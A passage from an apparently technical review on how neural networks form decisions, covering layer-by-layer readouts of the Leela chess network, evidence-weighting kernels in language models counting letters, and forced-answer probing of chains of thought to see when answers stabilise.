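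In one puzzle that the network solves, for example, the correct knight sacrifice ranks first after layers 6 to 8. A queen check that loses the queen ranks first after layers 9 and 10, the knight sacrifice after layer 11, and a rook move after layer 12. At the output, the knight sacrifice is first again, with a probability of 88%. Yet across the 10,000 positions, the median probability of the eventual move rises almost in a straight line before steepening near the end. The median hides these changes in individual positions, just as averaged LIP activity hides what happens on individual trials.

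The constant entropy is the weaker part of this evidence because the network rescales each square's hidden state to a standard size after every step, which could keep confidence from growing even if the total did. The layers also don't contribute equally, since the last feed-forward step produces a far larger output than the earlier ones. If most of the evidence came from the last few layers, a running total could still produce an early ranking that differs from the final one. So the results count against steady accumulation, but not against every kind of accumulation.

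### Forgotten puzzles

The layer-by-layer readout also revealed puzzles in which the correct move ranks first at some middle layer but no longer does at the output. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*. They searched about 900,000 puzzles using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, and found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 puzzles that passed the filters and were solved by the network. They also required the network to assign more than 50% probability to each correct continuation when given the later positions in the winning line. Forgotten puzzles also occur in four other Leela networks.

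Look-ahead still operates in these positions. The patching test detected it in 85.9% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles suitable for the test. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

But look-ahead could be present without being the reason the correct move ranked first. The readout gives each puzzle 15 chances to count as solved before the output, one at the input and one after each of layers 0 to 13. The correct first move is also a capture in 77.9% of forgotten puzzles and a check in 76.9%, and the early layers tend to favour captures. A crude preference for forcing moves would rank the correct move first in some of these puzzles by luck.

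A more direct test used 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move still ranked first after layer 13. Cutting the single look-ahead weight in L12H12 displaced the correct move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when all the head's other weights were cut. Also cutting a similar weight in a second head displaced it in 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for a similar control. Sandmann and colleagues treat these figures as lower bounds because the information can also travel by other paths. The results show that look-ahead supports a large minority of these overridden solutions, though some of the others may depend little on it.

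### One puzzle, layer by layer

In one forgotten puzzle, Black can capture a piece on f1 with the queen, giving check and forcing mate on the next turn. Every other legal move loses. The table shows the probabilities of this move and two others: a tempting queen capture on h2, which also gives check, and the queen retreat to c8, which gets the highest probability in the network's final output.

| Readout | Queen takes f1 (wins) | Queen takes h2 (loses) | Queen to c8 (loses) |
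|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| After layer 0 | 45.7% | 23.8% | 0.0% |
| After layer 5 | 66.5% | 23.6% | 0.0% |
| After layer 11 | 60.3% | 23.3% | 0.1% |
| After layer 12 | 88.3% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| After layer 13 | 30.6% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| Output | 5.8% | 0.2% | 37.0% |

The winning move is already the most likely after layer 0, but the network has not yet solved the puzzle. Four queen captures, including the winning move, share 98% of the probability. Through layer 11, the winning move is always less than four times as likely as the losing capture on h2. After layer 12, it is 27 times as likely. Layer 12 contains L12H12, so this change may well be when information about the coming mate reaches the first move.

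Two layers later, the solution has fallen to 5.8%. Cutting the one weight in L12H12 reduces this to 1.0%, so some of it still depends on look-ahead.

The network has a second output stage, the *value head*, which estimates the chances of winning. It gives Black a 1.4% chance in the puzzle position and a 99.8% chance in the position after the capture on f1. So the network can detect the win once the move is on the board, but neither of its outputs reflects the win beforehand. The pattern is similar, though less extreme, across the forgotten puzzles, where the average estimate is 21.6% before the correct move and 75.6% after it.

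### What removes the solution

In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still leads after the last attention step and loses the lead in the last feed-forward step. It leads one step earlier, after layer 13, in only 3,781 of the 8,648 puzzles, or 44%. The last attention step must therefore often restore the solution just before the feed-forward step removes it. Since the feed-forward step treats each square separately, it changes how much weight the network gives to information that has already arrived and can't bring in new information from elsewhere on the board.

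The moves that win this late contest are usually safer. The correct line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, and the network chooses a quiet move instead in 68.3%. To measure this preference, Sandmann and colleagues borrowed formulas from Stockfish 8, an older chess engine, that score features of a position such as king safety and threats. If c is one of these scores and π(m) is the probability that a layer gives to move m, the layer's preference for that feature is

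Δc = Σ π(m) × (c after m − c before m)

Late layers increasingly favour moves that protect their own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

The researchers then tested whether this preference causes the forgetting. They found the direction in the hidden states that most increases the preference for reducing threats, and shifted layer 13's hidden states in the opposite direction. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which they had used to choose the settings. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same kind of steering raised the solve rate from 88.6% to 92.4%. Random directions helped much less.

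Steering could work by making the network more aggressive rather than by uncovering hidden solutions. Puzzles favor aggressive moves, and in 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice. In the general set, the steered network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so steering must do more than recover earlier solutions.

Steering at layer 2 provides better evidence. In the forgotten puzzles it recovered, the preferences in the middle layers barely changed, and about three quarters of the correct move's gain in log odds came in the final layer. The steering had mostly weakened the override. A late preference for safety is therefore probably a major cause of forgetting, although the study doesn't identify how the network implements it.

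The same late processing usually improves the network's play. The final output is 598 Elo points stronger than the readout after layer 13, which corresponds to an expected score of 97% in games between them. The training objective is not at fault, because Leela's policy learns to match the results of search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of visits went to the correct move. The network seems to have learned a preference that works in ordinary games but fails in rare positions where the only good move looks reckless.

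### Dating the decision

A detector that dates the decision to the first layer where the solution appears would be wrong on every forgotten puzzle. Requiring higher confidence doesn't solve the problem. In the puzzle above, an 80% threshold would place the decision at layer 12, two layers before the network switches to a different move. Requiring a lasting lead doesn't help either, because the correct move leads after each of 14 consecutive layers.

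A causal intervention can show that a decoded solution contributes to the network's choice, but not that the choice is final. The look-ahead weight affects the probability of the winning move right up to the output, but the network plays another move. Language models have a similar gap between what a probe can decode and what the model decides.

Commitment is easy to test wrongly in a one-pass network. In Jenner and colleagues' patching experiment, the altered square has a large effect in early layers and little effect in late ones. The effect shrinks because the information moves, first to the third move's landing square and then to the first move's, but this could be mistaken for commitment. A proper test must change the evidence wherever it is stored at the layer being tested. For most forgotten puzzles, the network still ranks a different move above its final answer until the last feed-forward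 step, so even a proper test could not show commitment to that answer any earlier.

### Is the readout fair to middle layers?

All of this depends on reading middle layers through a policy head trained only on the last layer's output. A middle layer might store a good move in a form the policy head can't use, which would make the layer look weaker than it is.

This is a real concern because of how the network stores look-ahead. At layer 10, crucial information is on the third move's landing square. The policy head scores the first move from only the two squares involved in that move, so its output can miss this information until an attention head has moved it to one of them. During the plateau in playing strength between layers 5 and 11, the network may therefore be computing future moves on squares that the readout does not use.

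Sandmann and colleagues chose their method partly to limit distortion. They kept the scaling that later layers would apply but removed the constants those layers would add. Keeping the constants changed the solve rate by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer. The readouts also produce recognisable chess and get stronger with depth, so they recover some useful information, though perhaps not everything a layer contains.

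A common alternative, the tuned lens, trains a small translator for each layer to predict the network's final output. The translator would therefore learn to remove the disagreements with that output that define forgotten puzzles. Training it to predict the best move according to search would avoid this bias, but, as with other probes, the translator might find good moves that the network itself would not have found.

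A poor move at a middle layer is therefore weak evidence about what the layer contains. A correct move that later disappears is harder to explain as a misreading, especially near the end of the network, where the readout skips few steps. Some doubt remains even there, because the last feed-forward step has a large output and the policy head never normally receives hidden states without it. The most convincing cases are those where the correct move still leads after layer 13 and loses that lead when the researchers cut the look-ahead weights.

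## How language models weigh evidence that arrives in sequence

A language model reads its evidence as text, so a researcher can control every piece of it and measure how each piece affects the answer, without access to the model's hidden states. Psychologists do the same with people and animals. They vary the stimulus at random, record the choices, and use regression to estimate how much the stimulus at each moment affected the choice.

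### The kernel as a regression

The weights from this regression are the integration kernel. Code each item in a sequence as x = +1 if it favours option A, −1 if it favours option B and 0 if it favours neither. Then, over many sequences of T items, fit

y = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_T x_T + error

where y is the final preference for A over B, b is any constant lean towards one option, and each w is the weight of one position. An animal gives only a choice on each trial. A language model also assigns a probability to each answer, so y can be a graded score, which makes each trial more informative.

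If the items in the sequence A, A, A, B, B have equal weights, A wins by three to two. If their weights are 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6, A totals 0.8 and B totals 2.4, so the answer is B. Psychologists call this bias towards late evidence *recency*, and the opposite bias *primacy*.

### Counting letters, one per turn

In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) measured the kernels of seven language models. Each turn of a conversation shows one letter, and at the end the model must choose which of two target letters appeared more often. The researchers filled in the reply "WAIT" after every letter but the last, so the model always received the whole sequence. They collected two answers from the same conversation, one direct and one after up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning.

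The standard sequence had 40 letters, 22 of one target and 18 of the other. The difference between the two counts, divided by the total number of letters, is the *coherence*. It was 0.10 in this sequence and corresponds to motion strength in the dots task. Xue and colleagues varied the coherence from 0.05 to 0.20 and the sequence length from 20 to 60 letters. In one condition, they also mixed in irrelevant letters.

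They scored answers by −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct letter. Lower is better, and an uninformed 50% guess scores 0.69. The direct answers averaged close to 0.69, and were worse than that in all but the two conditions with the highest coherence. A model can score worse than a guess even if it usually chooses the correct letter, because overconfidence raises the score. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time but always gives 90% to its preferred answer scores 0.98.

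The kernel for direct answers had a small peak at the first letter, little weight through the middle and a steep rise at the end. Thinking made the kernel nearly flat and improved the score at every length and coherence.

The flat kernel is limited evidence of how a model reaches its answer. In a standard sequence the two counts always differ by four, so the x values add up to +4 or −4. If a model is always right and equally confident, its preference is an exact multiple of that sum, and the regression finds equal weights whatever procedure the model used. The kernel is more informative about the direct answers, where the models make mistakes.

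Even there, the kernel doesn't measure an internal accumulator. In a leaky accumulator, an item's final weight is its weight on arrival multiplied by the fraction that survives to the end, and a kernel gives only the product. A model that kept no running total and used mostly the latest turns when it answered could produce the same curve. The kernel also can't show when the model reached a decision, because it is aligned to positions in the sequence, whereas the kernel for Luo and colleagues' rats was aligned to an inferred moment of commitment.

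### Does thinking build the count or read it out?

Xue and colleagues consider two explanations for the improvement. Under the *construction* hypothesis, the model has no count to use when it answers directly, and it builds one by thinking. Under the *readout* hypothesis, the model already forms a count as the letters arrive, and thinking helps it use that count in its answer.

The first analysis measured attention, which determines how much a model draws on each earlier token. In the four models where attention could be recorded, attention to the letters was concentrated on the two ends of the sequence when the model answered, with or without thinking. So thinking doesn't work by spreading the last step's attention evenly across the letters. But a running total would probably be stored at the turn with the latest letter, so this pattern is compatible with readout of that total.

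The reasoning itself is better evidence for construction. In the trials that Xue and colleagues examined, attention moved through the letters in order while the model wrote out counts, sometimes going through them again to check. The final answer then attended to the written counts. These steps would be of little use if the model only had to read out a finished total. However, Xue and colleagues chose these trials as illustrations, and attention to a written count doesn't prove that the count determined the answer. They also didn't test whether the model's hidden states already contained a running count when it answered directly.

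Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, ran tests of this kind on a related task, in which a model counts records scattered through a long text. In Qwen3-8B without thinking, a classifier that read the hidden state at each of ten records predicted the running count correctly 46% of the time. When the model thought first and listed the records, the same kind of classifier, applied at the listed items, was right 98% of the time.

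Just before the answer, they then erased the hidden states at the original records but kept the written list. Accuracy stayed at 97% in Qwen and 70% in Gemma-4-E4B. When they instead erased the hidden states of the reasoning, accuracy fell to 1% and 15%. The answer therefore depends on what the model wrote, as the construction hypothesis predicts. In direct mode, the model has a rough count, since its 46% accuracy is far above the 10% expected by chance, but pushing the hidden state along the count direction did not reliably change the answer.

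Some models represent a count internally more accurately than they report it. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked models to count strings of identical items. In six open models, a linear probe on early layers gave the exact count between 69% and 96% of the time within the range where the model counted reliably, but a probe on the last layer did worse. According to Dai and Fan, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found the same pattern for letters within words. For models that count repeated actions in videos, *RepProbe* (2026) reports that a linear probe on the state that produces the answer is far more accurate than the answer itself.

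A probe on a string of identical items could be detecting the string's length, so Dai and Fan also replaced the hidden states of the last 8 to 12 items with those from a different string and let the sequence continue. In 10 of 13 cases, gpt-oss-20b then gave exactly the total implied by the transplanted count. gemma-4-26b did so in 9 of 20 cases, and gpt-oss-120b in 7 of 18. Later items were being added to a stored quantity, which is close to what an accumulator does.

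So language models can form a running count without thinking, at least for identical items, and readout remains possible in the letter task. But construction is the better explanation for that task, because the models go back through the letters, and because the answers in a similar task by Shan and colleagues depended on the written list.

Reasoning doesn't always help a model count. Dai and Fan tested 77 models with reasoning on and off, and measured the longest string that each model counted correctly more often than not. The median change in that length was zero, although reasoning used 224 times as many tokens. They suggest that a written count is useful only if the model can tie it to a place in the input, which is hard when the items are identical. In the letter task, every turn has a step number, so a model can list the letters without losing its place.

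Xue and colleagues' models use at most 12 billion parameters per token, and larger models may give better direct answers. Greater size hasn't removed the limit on counting, though. Dai and Fan tested 205 models, including frontier ones, and the limits they could locate were at most 627 items, with a median of 50.

### Reasoning length and difficulty

In the drift-diffusion model, harder choices take longer because weak evidence reaches the bound more slowly. In the letter task, however, reasoning length fell only slightly as coherence rose. It grew markedly with the number of letters in all seven models, and hardly changed when Xue and colleagues added irrelevant letters.

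The weak effect of coherence could just mean that the bound is low. An accumulator that stops at a lead of 10 letters needs on average about 92 letters at a coherence of 0.05 and 48 at 0.20, according to the formula for mean decision time. One that stops at a lead of 5 needs about 24 and 19, a much smaller difference.

The effect of length is harder to reconcile with a bound. At a fixed coherence, an accumulator needs the same number of letters on average whether the sequence has 40 or 60, provided it reaches the bound before the letters run out. But the models wrote more on longer sequences, even though these had larger final leads (six letters at length 60, against two at length 20). The token counts roughly fit a full recount, which has to go through every letter however clear the answer is.

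*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found something similar in logic problems of 20 to 250 statements. The number of statements reduced efficiency more than the problem's intrinsic difficulty did. Difficulty mattered mainly in the step from trivial to non-trivial problems.

Difficulty matters more in other tasks. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, found that models write longer chains of thought for the visual puzzles that take people longer. But across attempts at the same puzzle, models wrote more when they failed, while people took longer when they succeeded. The simplest drift-diffusion model predicts neither difference, since its right and wrong decisions take equally long on average. A correlation between reasoning length and human response time is therefore weak evidence that the two come from the same process.

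### Ten games with feedback

Xue and colleagues also tested whether practice would teach the models to count directly. Each model played ten 20-letter games in one conversation without thinking, and after each game it learned only whether its answer was right. Over the ten games, the probability of the correct letter fell even as the models became more confident, concentrating their choices more on one option. The models also gave the last letter more weight in the final three games than in the first three.

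The share of attention that went to the current game's letters fell from 4.5% to 3.8%, but the feedback may not have caused this. The conversation also grew with every game, and the added length alone might have lowered the share. A control with equally long conversations and no feedback would separate the two effects.

### Evidence weights in other tasks

Counting is an unusually strict task, since every letter should count equally. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) used a task in which the player also chooses what evidence to collect. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the others show red half the time. After 2 to 15 presses, the player has to name the biased button. Fifty people succeeded in about 61% of games, compared with 67.8% for the best possible strategy.

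To describe how each player weighted the evidence, the researchers fitted a memory parameter, β. When β is positive, evidence from k rounds ago has weight

exp(−βk)

so old evidence fades. When β is negative, the earliest evidence has the most weight, and β = 0 means equal weights. With β = 0.2, the first of 15 rounds would count only 6% as much as the last.

Some weak models favoured early evidence and others late evidence, although β is hard to estimate for a player who answers almost at random. Extended reasoning moved the models towards β = 0, much as thinking flattened the kernels in the letter task. In the eight models tested with and without it, extended reasoning reduced the accuracy lost through poor use of the evidence by 10.9 percentage points, but the accuracy lost through poor choice of buttons by only 3.0. Unlike the reasoning models, people lost more accuracy in drawing the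 conclusion than in choosing which buttons to press, which they did almost optimally.

Weights can also be equal but too large or too small overall. In *BayesBench* by Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters saw 100 flips of a biased coin, one per turn, and gave the probability that the next would be heads. Starting with no idea of the bias, the right estimate after h heads in t flips is

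(h + 1) / (t + 2)

or 74% after 30 heads in 40 flips. Small models often stayed too close to 50%, and larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 100%. Some small models also gave visibly different estimates when all the flips came in a single prompt, so the recency in the letter task may owe something to the one-letter-per-turn format.

Discounting old observations can help when the source of the data changes. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, found that three small model families do this when predicting a die or a stream of numbers. They fitted a factor γ that multiplies each observation's weight at every step, and it was below 1 for every model. With γ = 0.9, an observation from ten steps ago keeps 35% of its weight. Halfway through each stream, the die's favoured face or the average of the numbers changed, which made earlier observations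 misleading. Nothing changes in the letter task, so discounting can only do harm there.

### The same evidence in a different order

A more direct test for uneven weights is to reorder the evidence. If the order carries no information, it shouldn't affect the conclusion. People often fail this test. Hogarth and Einhorn's classic work, as summarised in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), found both primacy (more weight on early evidence) and recency (more weight on late evidence).

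*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed one informative item at position 1, 4, 7 or 10 among nine neutral ones. In four model configurations, including Qwen3 with and without a reasoning trace, the informative item moved the model's stated belief further when it came first than when it came later.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found the opposite tendency when a message proposes an answer to a model that already favours another. They describe the result as

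final log odds = c × initial log odds + effect of the message

A rational reasoner has c = 1. In arithmetic problems, c ranged from 0.20 to 0.65. At c = 0.4, initial odds of 9 to 1 shrink to 2.4 to 1 before the message has any effect. If the same discount applied at each new message, the first of two equally strong messages would have 40% of the second's weight, producing a recency kernel like the one in the five-letter example.

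Order can also affect how much evidence a model receives. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) shuffled the early evidence in medical cases and found that 29.0% to 52.9% of final outcomes changed, depending on the model. These figures include runs in which the model gave its diagnosis early. When both runs in a pair received all the shuffled evidence, their outcomes differed 6.2% to 20.6% of the time. This second range excludes one model that nearly always stopped too early for comparison.

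An apparent order effect may come from the content of the evidence rather than its position. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on growing portions of a conversation between a nurse and a patient. The models rated the urgency of the case on a five-level scale. Their agreement with the correct ratings barely improved after the first four turns, where the patient says what is wrong. Deleting those turns changed the agreement, but deleting later ones made almost no difference.

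Srirag and colleagues conclude that the models anchor on the opening. But when they moved it to the end of the conversation, agreement returned to its usual level once the models had read it. What the patient says in the opening seems to matter more than when they say it, although shuffling all the turns did affect the results.

The models did respond to the later turns, but in the four open models the new evidence lowered the probability of the correct rating, typically to between a half and a sixth of its earlier value. Turning on reasoning mostly didn't help. Weighting the turns more evenly can't correct a model that misjudges which rating the evidence supports.

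In another test, the models could wait for more of the conversation before giving a rating. Most answered after a quarter or half of the turns that followed the opening. Three expert clinicians who read conversations from the same set tended to wait longer, and their ratings closely matched the correct ones.

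## Interrupting a chain of thought to see when the answer settles

An integration kernel can't show when a language model's answer formed, so researchers force the model to answer at many points in the same chain of thought and look for the point after which its answer stays the same. This method measures when the answer stabilises rather than when the model commits to it.

### The procedure

*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) used an early version of the method, tracking the probability of the model's final answer after each reasoning step. Scalena and colleagues force an answer after every sentence of a finished chain by having the model complete the words "Therefore, the final answer is", always choosing the most probable next token. A program checks whether this forced answer is equivalent to the final one, so that 3/2 and 1.5 count as the same. It does not check whether either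 is correct, because a model can also settle on a wrong answer. The researchers record the probability of the answer's first token as their measure of confidence.

An answer's first token can be misleading because different answers can share it. In one of Qwen3-14B's chains the final answer is 49, which starts with the token "4", but so do 420 and 406. A high probability for "4" could therefore reflect 420 instead of 49. Scalena and colleagues discard every chain with this ambiguity, which is about 9% of chains on average but 57% for gemma-4 on the AIME 2025 competition problems.

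They also discard chains for problems the model answers correctly without reasoning, and chains that raise the probability of the correct answer by less than 0.5. All their results therefore come from problems where reasoning made a large difference.

### One large step

Scalena and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B on two sets of mathematics problems (MATH-500 and AIME 2025), logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond). In gpt-oss-20b's chains on MATH-500, confidence was usually close to either its level before any reasoning or its level at the end. In the median chain, the largest gain in confidence from a single sentence was 4.6 times the second largest.

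The *commitment boundary* is the sentence with the largest gain. Every chain has one by definition, even if its confidence rises smoothly. The 4.6 ratio is the finding, because a smooth rise would give a ratio near 1.

The boundary came after 13 to 23% of the chain's tokens on average in gemma-4, depending on the task, and after 43 to 68% in gpt-oss-20b. After the boundary, confidence stayed above the midpoint between its starting and final levels in every chain. The models wrote words such as "wait" and "but" about as often after the boundary as before it, so these words are a poor guide to whether the answer is still changing.

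To check that the text before the boundary matters more, Scalena and colleagues corrupted numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains on AIME 2025, shifting each by up to 5. When they corrupted 20% of the numbers before the boundary, 61% of the answers stayed the same, compared with 95% when they corrupted 20% of the numbers after it. When they corrupted half the numbers, the figures were 27% and 72%.

The comparison isn't quite even. When the researchers corrupted the numbers before the boundary, they also removed everything after it, so the model had no chance to notice the errors. When they corrupted the numbers after the boundary, they left the earlier text intact. Even so, corrupting the later numbers at the higher level changed 28% of the answers, which shows that the later text can affect the answer when it contains mistakes.

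Before the boundary, many chains pass through one or more confident answers that the model later drops. Scalena and colleagues call these *mid-guesses* and interpret them as hypotheses that the model considers and revises. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b's chains with mid-guesses averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those without. Different chains for the same problem also tended to share mid-guesses. In the median pair of chains, 71% of the distinct mid-guesses appeared in both.

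Some of these mid-chain answers may be intermediate results rather than guesses, because a model that has to give a number halfway through a calculation may give the last one it worked out. Scalena and colleagues mention that gemma-4 often produces intermediate results, like the 21 in 21 + 56 − 7 = 70. If the model answered 21 when interrupted at that point, it would be wrong to conclude that it had settled on 21 and later revised it. Reporting intermediate results would also explain why separate chains share mid-chain answers, since they go through the same steps.

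### A jump or a steep climb?

In the coin example, the decision variable is a sum of log odds, and each toss changes it by a similar amount. Scalena and colleagues measured probability instead, and a steady rise in log odds doesn't look steady as a probability. Log odds L correspond to a probability of

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−L))

which hardly changes when L is far from zero and changes quickly when L is near it.

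Suppose the log odds of the final answer rise evenly by 0.5 per sentence, from −6 to 6. The two largest gains in probability are then equal, at about 0.12 each. If the log odds rise by 4 per sentence over the same range, they take the values −6, −2, 2 and 6:

| Log odds | Probability | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.002 | |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.117 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.762 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.117 |

The largest gain is now 6.5 times the next, although every sentence added the same amount of evidence. A steep but steady drift can therefore look like a jump. Clustering near 0 and 1 is even weaker evidence of a jump, because 16 of the 25 probabilities in the slow climb are also below 0.1 or above 0.9.

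The ratio depends on where the sentence breaks fall as well as on how steep the drift is. With log-odds steps of 4, for example, a break exactly at zero makes the two largest gains equal. If the breaks fall at random, a steady drift can explain gpt-oss-20b's median ratio of 4.6 only if the log odds rise by about 6 per sentence, which multiplies the odds by about 400. At that rate, the climb from 1% to 99% takes about a sentence and a half. Random variation between sentences would lower the average drift needed, but not by enough to stretch the climb over a chain of several hundred tokens.

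Something does happen quickly in these chains, but the probabilities can't show whether support for the answer was building beforehand. A rise in log odds from −12 to −6 is as large as one from −3 to 3, but in probability it is only a rise from 0.000006 to 0.002, which is too small to see on a graph. Plotting the log odds of single chains would show whether they rise gradually before the boundary or stay flat. Scalena and colleagues have the data for this but report only probabilities.

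A model can make progress even while the log odds stay flat. To multiply 17 by 24, it might work out 340, then 68, then add them to get 408. The first two results may barely change the probability of 408, so that almost all of the increase comes with the last sentence. The earlier sentences were still necessary, which fits the damage done by corrupting numbers before the boundary. In a calculation like this, the steps produce the numbers needed to compute the answer, whereas each click a rat hears is a separate piece of evidence for its choice.

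Individual chains vary widely. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes one in which Qwen2.5-14B's probability for the answer rose from 0.00 to 1.00 in one step. In another, a model gave the right answer a probability of 0.97 from the first step but spent ten more steps calculating the average speeds of five runners. Scalena and colleagues' filters would remove most chains of the second kind.

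Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also report an abrupt change. They measured the entropy of forced answers in 100 chains and found that the average stayed high and then dropped sharply to a low level. But before averaging, they aligned the chains at the point where each one's entropy fell most steeply, which can create a sharp drop from noise alone. For example, if entropy in 50-step chains changes at random at each step, with a standard deviation of 1 and no trend, the steepest fall in each chain will average about 2.2, and the aligned average will drop by that amount at that point. Xu and colleagues also show some individual chains with abrupt drops, which are better evidence than the average.

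Their drop came 30 to 34% of the way through the chain on easy problems and 52 to 56% on hard ones. Scalena and colleagues found that the boundary depended mainly on the model rather than on difficulty. The two results may be compatible, because Scalena and colleagues had removed problems the model could solve without reasoning.

### How often the answer changes

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept the problems that models can answer immediately. They forced an answer after every sentence of the chain of thought in four tasks: answering multiple-choice questions, solving mathematics problems with one-token answers, writing a search query, and choosing a software tool. For Qwen3-4B, they report that the answer changed in only 32% of cases, and that the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change.

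These averages hide large differences between the tasks:

| Task (Qwen3-4B) | Answer never changed | Changes per chain | Changes after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 58.6% | 3.59 | 0.61 |
| Mathematics | 19.4% | 7.15 | 1.64 |
| Search query | 53.5% | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| Tool choice | 97.7% | 0.21 | 0.02 |

The model's choice of tool was nearly always settled before it began to reason, but its answer changed during the reasoning in about four fifths of the mathematics problems. Removing all the reasoning lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and by 60 points on mathematics.

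The last column exists because many changes lasted no more than three sentences before the answer switched back. Datta and colleagues treat these flips as noise, much as neuroscientists discount brief crossings of zero in a decoded decision variable. They smoothed the traces by accepting a new answer only after it had lasted for several consecutive sentences.

Smoothing affects when the answer appears to settle as well as the number of changes, because ignoring a late flip moves the last change earlier. Averaged over the four tasks, about 756 tokens follow the last change with smoothing, close to the reported 760, compared with 549 without it. On problems from AIME 2026, the share of the chain after the last change was 33% with smoothing and 16% without. A late flip can be treated as noise when predicting the model's final answer, since it helps little with that, but not when asking what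 the model would have answered if interrupted, since stopping during the flip would have produced a different answer.

The tool-choice figure also seems to come from very few chains. Only 2.3% of tool choices ever changed, which would be 23 of 1,000 chains, yet the task appears to have the same weight as the others in the average token count.

### Checking that leaves no trace

Datta and colleagues describe the reasoning after the last change as redundant, and Scalena and colleagues call the reasoning after the boundary *epiphenomenal*, meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer. But the model may then be checking an answer it can already give, and the method is badly suited to detecting such checks.

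Ten chains might each reach an answer halfway through and spend the second half checking it. In nine of them, the check passes. In the tenth, the model finds a mistake and corrects its answer near the end. The method would score the nine chains as half redundant and the tenth as a late decision. Neither score counts the checking as useful, although stopping all ten chains halfway would have left one answer wrong.

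The last change is identified with hindsight, so by definition no later sentence changed the answer. The five-click example is circular in the same way. Scalena and colleagues place their boundary at the largest gain rather than the last change, which is less circular because confidence could have fallen afterwards. They also warn against concluding that the later text is useless to the model.

Cutting chains without hindsight gives a fairer estimate. In *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), removing 67.4% of the reasoning tokens lowered accuracy by 8.6%. Most of the removed text did not affect whether the answer was right, but some of it did. A settled answer is much easier to recognise after the chain has ended. When Xu and colleagues tried to detect the drop in entropy as it happened, their method saved only 11.1% of tokens on difficult benchmarks.

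Their detector is itself an accumulator. After each step it computes Z, the log of how much more likely the current entropy is if the model has settled than if it hasn't, and updates a running total:

S = max(0, previous S + Z)

When S reaches a threshold, the detector stops the model. This rule closely resembles the sequential probability ratio test, but the researchers apply it from outside the model, so it is not evidence that the model itself decides this way.

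Early stability also doesn't show that the model had committed to its answer. In the problem about the five runners, the model could name the fastest at once, but it might still have changed its answer if a researcher had altered one runner's time partway through the calculations. A different example from *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* suggests that the written work can be nearly irrelevant to the answer. Llama 3.1 8B gave the correct option a probability of at least 0.89 throughout 15 steps, even though its written calculation arrived at 0.5 metres per second instead of the correct 1.58.

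### The answer now and the answer at the end

Whether further reasoning is worthwhile depends on how the answer available now compares with the one the model would reach by continuing. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, give each its own probability of being correct:

- π is the chance that the answer is correct if the model has to stop now. They call this the *commitment*, though it has nothing to do with whether new evidence could change the answer.
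- Φ is the chance that the final answer will be correct if the model continues. They call this the *verdict*.

Two chains can both have a 50% chance of ending in a correct answer (Φ), while the chance of being correct if stopped now (π) is 75% in one and 25% in the other. Stopping now would help the first and hurt the second, but a probe that predicts only whether the final answer will be correct can't distinguish them.

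They define *drift* as the expected change in π over the next step, given everything the model has written so far. This is not the drift v of the drift-diffusion model. When the chain ends, the current answer is the final answer, so π and Φ must be equal. It follows that

π − Φ = −(expected sum of all the drift still to come)

If π is 75% and Φ is 50%, continuing is expected to cost 25 percentage points.

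Φ itself has no drift. An accurate forecast already accounts for everything the model might do later, so its next change is zero on average. For example, if the next step is equally likely to raise the chance of eventual success to 80% or lower it to 20%, that chance is already 50%. A steady forecast of the final result is therefore not evidence that the current answer is stable.

For an ideal accumulator, drift in π is never negative. More evidence can mislead it on a particular trial, but can't make it less accurate on average, because it weighs evidence correctly. Negative drift would mean that a model was making worse use of the evidence it already had.

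Zhou and colleagues forced an answer every 512 tokens in chains of thought that a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 produced on MATH-500. In each chain, they took the first point where the forced answer was correct, if it came within the first 2,048 tokens. This gave 379 points, and they ran four fresh continuations from each. They chose the points without looking at how the chains ended, which avoids the hindsight problem.

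Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average. All four continuations kept the correct answer at 348 of the 379 points. Most of the losses came from a few problems. *Know When to Stop* (2026) describes two extreme cases from AIME 2025 in which a model found the correct answer, moved away from it, and ran out of tokens without giving an answer.

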